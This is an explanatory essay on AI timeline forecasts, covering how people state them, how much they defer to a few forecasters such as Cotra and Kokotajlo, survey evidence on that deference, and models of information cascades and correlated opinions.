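# AI timelines: deference, gut feel, and whether people believe the dates they state

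## What does a person mean by "my AI timeline"?

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach some defined level. People usually state only the median, the year by which they think that level of AI is as likely as not to exist. Most mean transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many say AGI (artificial general intelligence) for roughly the same thing, though their definitions vary. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, discuss timelines constantly because practical choices depend on them, such as whether to start a five-year PhD or fund slow foundational research. Many people who state a timeline took it from someone else or from a general impression of how fast AI is moving, and a listener can't tell this from the year alone.

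Suppose a student tells a career adviser, "my median is 2032." The adviser still doesn't know what kind of AI he means, how much probability he puts on 2028 or 2050, where he got the number, or how confident he is in it. Confidence is easy to confuse with spread, which is the width of the probability distribution. Confidence here means how much new evidence it would take to shift the whole distribution, so someone can be very confident in a very wide distribution.

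### Which AI, and which year

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses several milestones. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists once an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones that are harder to reach. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.

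AI companies have their own terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition of the term, which Redwood Research quotes in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, includes intellectual ability at or above that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

Some people who talk about timelines mean an event rather than a capability. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several: the first large effect on the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, visible takeover by AIs, and human extinction. A person could expect the first large physical effect in 2029 and think extinction will never happen.

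Even when the milestone is fixed, the year a person gives could be the mode, the median or another statistic. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many readers took the title as the date by which the authors expected it. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the mode because AI can't arrive before today but can arrive very late, which gives timeline distributions a long right tail.

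### One timeline in full

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, gave an unusually complete statement of his timeline in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, then gives separate distributions for what comes after it.

| Milestone | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI: able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
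| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | under 3 years after AGI | under 10 years | no figure |
| AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year after AGI | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year | under 2 years after AGI | under 10 years | under 50 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | under 3 years after AGI | under 10 years | under 50 years |

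Alexander could have accurately summarized the first row as "My median is 2034", but that would have left out most of what he thinks. He wrote about eighteen months before the end of 2027, so he was giving AGI a 25% chance of arriving within eighteen months and a 25% chance of taking more than eighteen years. Someone else could have the same median but put 25% on AGI by 2032 and 75% on AGI by 2036. That person would have little reason to prepare for AGI next year or to start a project that won't produce results until 2050, while on Alexander's numbers both are worth some effort.

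Alexander could have given other years just as honestly. His modal scenario has AGI in 2031, more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s, and the point of no return around then or in the early 2040s. His timeline could therefore be 2031, 2034 or "about 2040", depending on what the questioner means.

The numbers are conditional on there being no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research. In the same post, Alexander gives about a 40% chance that the US and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. Presumably some of that chance is for a pause before AGI, which would make the date he actually expects later than the one in the table.

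He says that he "mostly" defers to the AI Futures Project's current timelines, though he also offers arguments of his own, chiefly that AI systems keep completing longer tasks. Of the project's two best-known forecasters, he prefers Eli Lifland's later dates to Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones. This is partly because he agrees with Lifland more in conversation, and partly because he can't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow progress in algorithms.

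### What counts as deferring

Deference is adopting or moving towards another person's view because of who holds it, not because one has assessed the reasons. A commenter on a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, pointed out that people use the word for at least three different things, and that a person's answer can depend on which one is meant.

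Suppose the student puts 90% on AGI before 2050, and a forecaster he respects says 70%. He could adopt her probability, or move towards it and say 80%. He could also treat her opinion as one more piece of evidence, which might raise his probability above 90%. She thinks AGI before 2050 is more likely than not, and if she got there from evidence he has never seen, her opinion supports his.

The same commenter cited a formal result for this last case: multiply the two people's odds. The student's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, the forecaster's 70% is odds of 7 to 3, and the product is 21 to 1, or about 95%. The rule makes sense when both people started from even odds and then collected separate evidence, since each person's odds then measure the strength of what that person found. If they both got their views from the same blog post, multiplying counts the post twice. So one conversation can leave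 the student at 70%, 80% or 95%, and "I defer to her" doesn't tell anyone which. (The author of the post thought the Forum's usual sense of the word was closest to treating an opinion as evidence.)

In all these cases, people defer to someone because she probably knows better. People also defer to authority, going along with a view because of a role or an agreement. An employee whose director plans for AGI by 2030 may write his project plan around 2030 while privately expecting 2045. This isn't dishonest, and organisations could hardly coordinate without it. The problem is that after a year of writing 2030 into plans, he may forget he was only deferring to authority and start giving 2030 as his own forecast, although nobody ever gave him a reason to believe it.

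If the forecaster explains why she expects progress to slow, and the student checks her argument and finds it good, he has been persuaded and is not deferring to her. The Forum post defines deferring as taking into account what others believe and how trustworthy they are, without engaging with their arguments.

That distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply to oneself. Another commenter described someone who hears "AI is N years away" followed by technical reasons, and thinks the reasons persuaded him when he was actually trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments, or not known them. A rough check is to imagine hearing the same argument from a stranger. If it would have changed the listener's timeline half as much, about half of the change was deference.

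### Before and after counting other people's opinions

An independent impression, which some people call an inside view, is the view a person reaches from arguments and evidence they have assessed, before giving weight to what others believe. It can be built entirely from other people's arguments, as long as the person has assessed them. An all-things-considered view is the view they hold after also giving weight to what others believe.

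Suppose the student has studied the trends and puts 20% on AGI by 2030. A group of forecasters he trusts says 50%. He gives their estimate twice the weight of his own, so he takes (20 + 2 × 50) / 3 and gets 40%. His independent impression is 20% and his all-things-considered view is 40%. When he decides whether to start a PhD, he should use 40%, because that is his best estimate. When a friend who already follows those forecasters asks what he thinks, 20% is the more useful answer, because it is the only part the friend hasn't heard.

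Professional forecasters make the same kind of adjustment, sometimes to a number inside a model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The method takes the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the current factor at 2 and the factor for an Automated Coder at 20, so the result has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.25 doublings. He calculated a doubling time of 3.6 months from staff surveys at Anthropic. He also drew on private estimates from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He then used 5 months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both felt that the true figure was longer.

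Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in about 15 months (around November 2027) at 3.6 months per doubling, and in about 21 months (May 2028) at 5 months per doubling. Deference to two colleagues therefore moved the simple model's date by half a year. The authors deserve credit for writing this step down, because a reader who saw only the final date would have taken it for the output of a calculation.

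The same update also uses "all-things-considered" for a forecast adjusted for a model's limitations rather than for other people's views. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but his all-things-considered figure was 60%. He lowered it because he thought 70% was too confident and the model left out too much, including unknown problems that would push the date back.

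Everything so far assumes that people report the view they have, but a person's stated timeline can differ from their held timeline without them lying. The stated timeline is the one they give when asked, and the held timeline is the one that determines what they expect to see and, when it matters to a choice, what they do.

### Published forecasts in late 2026

The earliest dates come from people who reacted to a November 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much Anthropic's own AI speeds up its research. Lifland and colleagues now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave about a one-in-three chance of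 superintelligence within a year if the current pace continues, according to a Japanese article carried by Head Topics (2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Longer forecasts date from before that report. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until AGI had fallen from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Toby Ord, the author of *The Precipice*, gave a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has the latest median of these, 2045, for the full automation of remote work.

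Differences in definition explain some of this range, but not its widest gap. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is, if anything, a harder standard than Erdil's, since it requires beating top experts at virtually all tasks. Yet the AI Futures authors think it could well arrive before 2028, about seventeen years ahead of his median. Part of the gap may be due to their assumption of no slowdown, and part to Erdil having made his forecast before METR's report. Most of it looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Track records don't settle that disagreement, although Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that progress over the previous eighteen months was faster than expected by both experts and superforecasters, who are selected for their strong scores on short-range questions.

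Some informed people also reject the evidence behind the early dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons measured on benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in real work. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. In OpenAI's data on its own internal use, the horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. If Naam is right, forecasts that rely on such extrapolations are too early, though his objection applies less directly to METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

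The November revisions also show that stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether a forecast will hold. In August, AI Futures wrote that its timelines had barely changed and that it felt somewhat more confident in them, in part because its evidence had improved. Less than three months later, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. METR had reported an acceleration that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance. Repeating Alexander's June numbers now poses a related problem, because he tied them to the AI Futures forecasts, which have since changed.

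METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, and he quotes METR as saying that the public version leaves out some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. People who shortened their timelines because of the report were responding to evidence, but they were also deferring to METR, to a degree few of them could quantify.

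## How many people worked out their own timeline, and whose do the others repeat?

Nobody knows what share of the people who state a timeline worked it out for themselves. Only one survey seems to have covered whom people defer to, and it is four years old and had 91 self-selected respondents. The other evidence is anecdotal, mostly forum comments in which people describe their own habits or complain about other people's. These anecdotes suggest that few people work out their own timelines and that many of the numbers come from a few forecasters.

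### The 2022 survey

In October 2022 the researcher Sam Clarke posted *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. He suspected that few of the people who reported timelines had formed independent impressions, and that everything the community knew about timelines might come from about ten people. The post linked to a short survey open to anyone.

In *Deference on AI timelines*, Sam Clarke (2023) reported whom 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related forum about rationality and AI, said they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines. People who relied on their own independent impression could name themselves.

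The most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each with at least twice as many mentions as any other. Cotra then worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. She had written the "Bioanchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky (co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) and Holden Karnofsky (co-founder of Open Philanthropy). Each of these four got at least about twice as many mentions as anyone below them.

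A simple tally counts first and third choices equally, so Clarke also computed a weighted score, with 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. The order changed slightly, but the same two answers stayed well ahead, followed by the same four people.

Even this short list overstates the number of separate sources. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bioanchors report into one cluster and MIRI and Yudkowsky into another, because the views within each depend on similar assumptions or arguments. *AI timelines deference*, mccaffary's repository of the analysis code, lists co-writing a report and repeatedly expressing similar views in public as signs of this. Kokotajlo had his own cluster. The five most-named people other than "myself" therefore fall into three clusters. A respondent who filled in the three blanks with Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano was mostly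 relying on one body of argument.

Clarke found more variety further down the list than he had expected, but he suspected that some of those less popular people deferred to the popular ones, which would mean more deference than the answers show. Respondents also gave less weight than he expected to Metaculus and to surveys of AI researchers. A commenter, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that Epoch AI had given more weight to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, and less to Cotra. The ranking therefore reflects whom these forum users trusted, and another group of careful readers could have chosen other people.

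Clarke acknowledged that the survey's sample probably represents neither forum users nor people who make decisions based on timelines, and that he didn't ask respondents for their reasons or how much weight they gave each person. Someone who relied almost entirely on Cotra therefore looks the same in the results as someone who put her slightly ahead of two others.

He also left respondents to decide where deference ends and an independent impression begins. In his 2022 post's example of a clearly reported timeline, the speaker has put their own numbers into the Bioanchors framework after half an hour's thought and got a median of 2030, but hasn't read enough to know whether they accept all the assumptions. That person could honestly have answered "myself", "Cotra" or "Bioanchors".

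People can also move away from a view because of who holds it, but the survey didn't give respondents a way to report this. One commenter on the 2022 post called it anti-deference and gave the example of a safety researcher who hears that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, thinks current systems can't lead to AGI, and responds by expecting AGI sooner.

### What later surveys asked

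People gave these answers a month before the release of ChatGPT and would probably answer differently now. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. She thinks they understand the important conceptual arguments about as well as she does and have far more hands-on experience with advanced AI. Anyone who kept deferring to Cotra was then indirectly deferring to them. Kokotajlo also partly defers to Greenblatt, and Scott Alexander to the AI Futures Project. METR and AI Futures might well rank near the top in a new survey, but that is a guess.

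No one appears to have repeated Clarke's survey, and later surveys have mostly asked people only for dates. In *Quick polls on AI timelines*, users of the Effective Altruism Forum placed themselves on a scale of 21 dates, and their median for AGI was 2035. The organisers of a 2026 meeting of leading figures in existential risk also asked attendees when they expected AGI, and the median among the 59 who agreed to publication was 2033. Neither survey asked where the dates came from, so it's impossible to tell how far the two groups were repeating the same forecasts rather than reaching similar dates independently.

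The forum poll would have recorded each answer as a point on the same scale, but some of the comments under it show that people reached their answers in different ways. One voter said they had "zero expertise" and were "rubbish at prediction", then said that large language models probably wouldn't get to AGI. Another had extrapolated a METR chart and added some years for tasks on which AI was improving more slowly. A third user drew random numbers, got 2158 and then 2083, and said he had no idea which was the better median. He was nonetheless sure that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2035, and put the chance far below 1 in 10,000.

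The most important missing question is how long people have spent on their view. Someone who spent two hundred hours on a forecast and someone who spent twenty minutes can both say "myself", and no survey has separated them. A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post suggested also asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, and then asking again. Varying whether the other person was an expert, a professor in an unrelated field or a layperson would show whom people move towards, which they may not know. This experiment would be cheap, but apparently nobody has run it.

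### Why "myself" is probably overcounted

Clarke was surprised by how many respondents named themselves. He thought people with their own views might have been keener to respond, partly because it's "cool to say you have inside views". Another user, jtm, replied that anonymity wouldn't remove this bias, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own. jtm suggested the results might show whom people *claim* to defer to.

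The pressure extends beyond AI. A commenter on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* described an undercurrent of feeling that really smart people should have their own well-considered views on everything important. The commenter thought this was impossible because no one has the time, and wanted to reassure people who felt bad about deferring. Such people have a reason to write "myself".

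One respondent later more or less withdrew their answer. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the results, they said they couldn't remember answering "inside view" but probably had, because they were overeager at the time to claim one. They described their actual view as a mix of confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, an unprincipled weighting of other people's forecasts, and strong intuitions that came at least as much from the people around them as from evidence. They knew that Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and that Kokotajlo had said five or seven years. Those numbers had shaped their own, although they would have given both forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

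This is only one person, but the mistake must be easy to make. The respondent wasn't lying, and had presumably disagreed with Cotra on particular points, which feels like having a view of one's own. But a person can reject half of a forecaster's assumptions and still get their sense of a reasonable year from that forecaster.

Technical arguments make deference even harder to notice. The commenter in the previous section who warned that people use technical reasons as an excuse to trust the speaker also claimed that technical evidence heard from someone else is "nearly always disguised testimonial evidence". Another user admitted to having made this mistake many times. The claim is too strong, since a listener can often check an argument by reading the data behind it or looking for the best reply. But few people do this after a conversation at a party, and someone who remembers the argument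 without having checked it may well count it as their own.

Even people who have worked out their own timeline can find it hard to say how much of it comes from others. A commenter on *Broad timelines* who had given detailed probabilities said he usually states figures close to what he would think without deferring, so that other people don't defer to numbers that already include deference. He said he couldn't fully separate his own view from deference, because his views came from talking to a wide range of people. He thought including deference would make his distribution a bit wider and its median later.

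Other errors undercount independent impressions. A respondent who had carefully checked Cotra's report and agreed with it might have named her out of modesty, although that agreement is an independent impression by the definitions used here. Neither error can be measured from the survey, but Clarke's surprise, the social pressure and the near-retraction all suggest that the overcount is larger.

One commenter on the 2022 post had spent a year asking people whom they deferred to on timelines, and mostly got no answer. Some said only that they had heard their timeline from a lot of people. In 2018, the same commenter had heard more than a dozen people say that AI was about to reach a certain threshold, because many smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who said they had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head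 of DeepMind. AI reached the threshold about a year later, so the forecast was good, but the dozen people who repeated it may have added little or nothing to what Hassabis had said.

### Repeating reasons

In December 2024 Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, asked for the best arguments for very short timelines, of about five years or less. He kept seeing the same three reasons. Some people said they had thought about it a lot but wouldn't explain their reasoning, so listeners couldn't assess it. Others deferred to employees of the leading AI companies who believed in such timelines, and others relied on a gut feeling based on recent progress.

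Some answers tried to give an argument. One user wrote that people should give very short timelines a significant chance because forecasters know roughly where AI is and how fast it is moving, but not how far away AGI is. The same user also argued that language models already do much of what people do. The first argument is sound as far as it goes, but it supports a wide distribution, with a lot of probability on late dates as well as early ones. It gives no reason to put the median three years away.

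Another answer defended Sotala's second reason, arguing that if only one company is building a product and its staff say what it will do, outsiders should believe them unless they have a very strong argument against it. The user thought the staff's opinion mattered much more than academic researchers' opinions. That may be right, but it's a case for deferring to the companies, and someone who accepts it still hasn't assessed the staff's reasons.

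Sotala wrote before *AI 2027* appeared. People with short timelines can now cite far more published arguments, so they can more easily give a reason when asked, whether or not they have assessed it.

In a LessWrong exchange, one participant argued that everyone with short timelines can repeat sentences that somebody once came up with for a legitimate reason, but that many of them never came up with any such sentence themselves by trying to work out when AGI would come. He said they had the timeline first and picked up the sentences afterwards, and that in this sense their timelines are "totally vibes based" even though good arguments exist.

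Another participant objected that it's normal and appropriate to change one's mind because of other people's arguments. He hadn't come up with most of the ideas behind his own timeline, but he had thought about them and judged whether they seemed true. He believed most people do the same. He also offered to bet on what AI would be able to do in five years, and asked what else he was supposed to be doing.

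The critic replied that people who have really assessed an argument can have an interesting conversation about it. They have examples that survive questioning, open questions of their own, and some idea of what would change their mind. In his experience, most people with short timelines had none of this. He said he could have such conversations with several people he thought were wrong, so he wasn't just objecting to the conclusion.

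The objector is right that borrowing an argument doesn't weaken it, as long as the borrower has assessed it. How many people do that is a factual question, which both participants answered by generalizing from people they had met. The critic's test is still useful, because someone who has checked an argument can answer a follow-up question such as "what's the weakest step in that argument?" more easily than someone who has only heard it. But the test will fail some people who are shy or inarticulate, and pass some who have heard the follow-up questions before.

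A third participant thought the complaint applied to nearly everything, since people base most beliefs they can't easily verify on a general impression, and this often works well. The critic partly agreed, but thought it was a bad idea to rely on general impressions for timelines, because many decisions depend on them, the field is unusually uncertain, and hype spreads easily. He said more than five funders had turned down work on human intelligence enhancement, telling him it didn't matter because timelines were short.

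### Why so few people do the work

The obvious reason people repeat someone else's timeline is that working out their own takes so much time. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a first-person essay from March 2026, points out that a fully independent forecast would require learning machine learning from scratch, ignoring every existing forecast and building one's own model of how AI improves with more computing power. Nobody recommends this. But even assessing other people's models takes many hours, and a nurse or civil servant deciding whether to change careers needs that time for other things.

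Working out your own timeline can also seem to have little benefit. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that a plan which changes every time a new model comes out probably wasn't robust enough, and that some people would have been better off knowing 90% less of the timelines discussion. Someone who would apply for the same job whether AGI was coming in 2031 or 2037 has little practical reason to work out which is more likely.

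The 2026 essayist reasoned that Kokotajlo and Cotra were smarter, had spent thousands more hours on the question and had better information, so trying to improve on their forecasts was pointless. But the essayist still had to choose between them, couldn't tell which traits made a forecaster more likely to be right, and suspected that the forecasters had already considered any trait that came to mind. Half joking, the essayist considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it and planning a career around the result.

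Disagreement among experts discouraged the essayist from thinking independently, though it might be expected to do the opposite. The essayist spent the time deciding whom to trust, which felt rigorous and humble, and never got to the arguments about AI. The essay ends by rejecting this approach and concludes that learning enough to follow the arguments "surely doesn't take that long".

People who can't judge a forecast themselves tend to judge the person who made it. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* gives two obvious reasons for giving Yudkowsky's views a lot of weight: he had probably thought about the topic longer than anyone else, and he developed many of the original arguments about AI risk. It then argues that his record of dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions at least cancels out these reasons. Checking that record also takes work. One commenter on Clarke's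 2022 post had found Yudkowsky's account of unfriendly AI plausible but said they were mostly deferring to him, because they had noticed he was much smarter than they were.

AI companies have some relevant evidence that outsiders don't, such as how their unreleased models perform and how well their latest training methods work. One LessWrong user moved their timeline forward to about 2027 or 2028 after reading posts by employees of OpenAI and xAI, because those employees had inside information. Until the models are released, outsiders can't check what the employees say and can only decide how far to trust them.

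Feedback on timelines is also slow, and the critic in the LessWrong exchange contrasted this with everyday skills. Most people learn not to leave wet clothes in a heap after finding mould on them a few times. Someone who says in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2036 may wait ten years to find out whether they were right. In the meantime they can check shorter-term predictions, such as what AI will be able to do next year, but only if their timeline implies any. People who worked out their date from a model of progress can usually derive such predictions from it, but those who took the date from Cotra or Kokotajlo may only be able to check whether that forecaster has changed their mind.

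## What goes wrong when many people repeat the same few forecasters?

Repeating a good forecaster does no harm by itself, but it can mislead listeners who can't tell repetition from new evidence. They may count twenty people who got their timeline from Ajeya Cotra as twenty people who each found a reason to believe it. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied a version of this problem called an information cascade, in which people copy earlier opinions and agreement grows without new evidence.

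### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the original model. People decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new variety of corn, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way with some fixed probability, say 70%. Each also sees what everyone earlier chose, but not why.

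*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes people who choose in turn whether to adopt something. Ann goes first and has only her own evidence, so she adopts if it's favourable. Bob goes second and can work out her evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.

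Suppose Ann and Bob both adopt. Carol knows that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Even if her own evidence is unfavourable, there's a 57% chance that adopting is right, so she adopts. She would have adopted whatever her evidence was, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. The fourth person is in the same position as Carol and adopts too. The hundredth person sees 99 adoptions that reflect the evidence of at most two people.

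If Ann and Bob choose differently, Carol has to rely on her own evidence and the process starts again. But with 70% reliable evidence, the first two people choose alike 79% of the time. In the long run, the group settles on the right choice about 75% of the time, barely better than the 70% each person would manage alone. If they could see each other's evidence, they would almost always eventually choose correctly.

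A group can choose worse when a better-informed person goes first. If Ann goes first and her evidence is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, Bob and everyone after him copy her regardless of their own evidence, so the group is only as accurate as Ann. Well-known timeline forecasters may have a similar effect, since they know more than most people and publish before most people have thought about the question.

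These cascades break easily, because everyone in the model understands how little evidence is behind them. Even public evidence weaker than one person's private evidence can make the next person use her own evidence again. If each person's evidence is 75% reliable, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of following the right cascade. An average of ten public announcements per thousand people, each as reliable as one person's evidence, raises that chance to 98%.

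### How conversation about timelines differs

People who discuss timelines state years and probabilities, while Ann and Bob could only adopt or reject. If Bob had been able to say "50%", Carol would have known that his evidence conflicted with Ann's. Cascades of the original kind generally don't form when people answer on a continuous scale and every answer shifts a little with private evidence. But many decisions based on timelines are yes or no. A student who hears that two friends have left their PhDs to work on AI safety learns about as much from their choices as Carol learned from Ann's and Bob's.

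People can also ask each other for reasons. But in their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that wrong cascades can still happen if asking takes even a little effort, because at some point earlier opinions seem reliable enough that people don't bother to ask what's behind them. With timelines, asking often doesn't work anyway, as the commenter who tried it for a year found.

Carol knows that Bob saw Ann's choice, so she can allow for it. People discussing timelines rarely know who heard what from whom, which makes matters worse. Eyster and Rabin (2010) model people who treat each earlier opinion as if its holder had consulted nobody. After watching 100 people go in turn to the same restaurant, a rational person infers about two pieces of evidence in its favour, while a naive person infers 100.

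Stating precise numbers doesn't stop people from overcounting early evidence. In the main model, people reveal exactly what they believe, but the second person's belief already includes the first person's evidence, so the third person, who listens to both, counts that evidence twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the count doubles with each further person. The tenth person counts the first person's evidence 256 times and her own once. If the early evidence is misleading, the group can become certain of the wrong answer, which happened in 11% of the simulations. People in the original model are also often wrong, but they know they could be.

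Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that their assumption is extreme, and real listeners presumably allow for some copying. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) doubt that people could ever allow for all of it. People can also allow for too much. In another model in the 2021 review, people who overestimate how much others copy never settle on an answer, because they give almost no weight to a long run of agreement and a few dissenters can change their minds. Someone who dismisses every short timeline as copied from Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar mistake if some of the people who hold those timelines checked his arguments.

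### Counting one source four times

Suppose a student thinks there is a 25% chance of AGI by 2032, or odds of 1 to 3. He then reads a forecaster's report and decides that he would be three times as likely to see this evidence if AGI were coming by 2032 as if it weren't. He multiplies his odds by this likelihood ratio of 3 and gets 3 to 3, or 50%.

Now suppose that he never sees the report, but hears its conclusion from four people at a conference. He doesn't know that they all got it from the same report, so he counts them as four sources and multiplies his odds by 3 four times. His odds go from 1:3 to 81:3, or 27:1, a probability of about 96%. This would be correct if each person had found separate evidence. Since they are all repeating one report, he should still be at 50%.

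He could reasonably go a little higher if the four had done more than repeat the report. If each had looked for mistakes in it and found none, and each check had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, he would get to about 67%. He can't tell whether they checked unless he asks.

The error also makes him hard to persuade. Suppose he later finds evidence that progress is slowing, with a likelihood ratio of 3 in the other direction. If he had counted the report once, he would fall from 50% to 25%. Because he counted it four times, he falls only from 96% to 90%, and he probably feels that he has taken the new evidence seriously.

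### How many independent opinions there are

There is a standard formula for how much a set of related opinions is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of opinions and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two people's errors. A ρ of 0 means you can't predict one person's error from another's, and a ρ of 1 means they all make the same error. The effective number is how many independent opinions, each as accurate as these, would give an equally precise average.

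*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the number of independent opinions, m, whose average has the same variance as the average of n correlated opinions. If each opinion has variance v and any two of the n opinions have correlation ρ, their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent opinions has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 20 opinions and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent opinions is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 1.6. If each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 years, the average of these 20 forecasts would typically be wrong by about 7.9 years, compared with about 2.2 years if the forecasts were independent.

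Asking more people barely helps. No matter how many are asked, the effective number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Here that limit is about 1.7, so two equally good forecasters with unrelated errors are more informative than a thousand of these. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already called such upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

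The correlation of 0.6 is an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured it for AI timelines. A model of voting in *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives some idea of how much copying would produce it. In the simplest case, if people each follow the same opinion leader with probability π and otherwise decide independently, the correlation between any two of them is π². A correlation of 0.6 would require them to follow the leader about 77% of the time. If they follow the leader half the time, the correlation is 0.25, and 20 people count as about 3.5 independent ones.

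Close agreement doesn't show that forecasters' errors are correlated, because 20 excellent forecasters working separately would also agree closely. Cooke and Kallen measured the correlation by asking experts several questions with known answers, recording whether each expert's median was above or below the truth, and checking whether experts tended to be too high or too low on the same questions. In one study they examined, every expert's errors were positively correlated with the others'. Nobody can do this for the arrival of AGI until it happens, though forecasters' shorter-range predictions could give a hint.

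Bioanchors, Cotra's report, may be an example of a shared error. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* argued that the report's method would have greatly overestimated the computation needed for abilities AI already had, such as vision. Another commenter defended the report as the best public model by many measures, but agreed that its estimates of the computation needed were too high by orders of magnitude. If they were right, everyone who relied on the report had a timeline that was too long for the same reason, and averaging their answers couldn't remove the error.

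The formula is for averages and can mislead when applied to majority votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* points out that adding voters can keep making a majority more sensitive to the evidence even after the effective number has stopped growing. The formula is close enough for someone who uses the typical forecast among their acquaintances as an estimate.

### What Clarke was worried about

In his 2022 post, Clarke named three possible effects of everyone relying on the same ten or so people. The first was overconfidence, meaning that people's timelines would be too resilient, as in the student's case. He added that the whole community could think it had mostly worked out the timelines question just because its members kept hearing the same views.

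His second worry was that people who talk to each other most would converge on similar timelines without good reason. Eyster and Rabin describe a similar situation in a model where three people repeatedly take turns stating their beliefs, and each gets new private evidence every round. Any of them would eventually find the right answer alone. But if they take each other's statements at face value, they can talk each other into the wrong one, so on average they would do better not to listen. Three housemates who discuss timelines every week could do the same thing if each mistakes their own opinion, repeated by the others, for an independent one.

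Clarke thought this clustering could sometimes be useful, because the field should include people doing serious work from different assumptions, and such people tend to work in groups. That seems right as long as the groups know they are working from an assumption.

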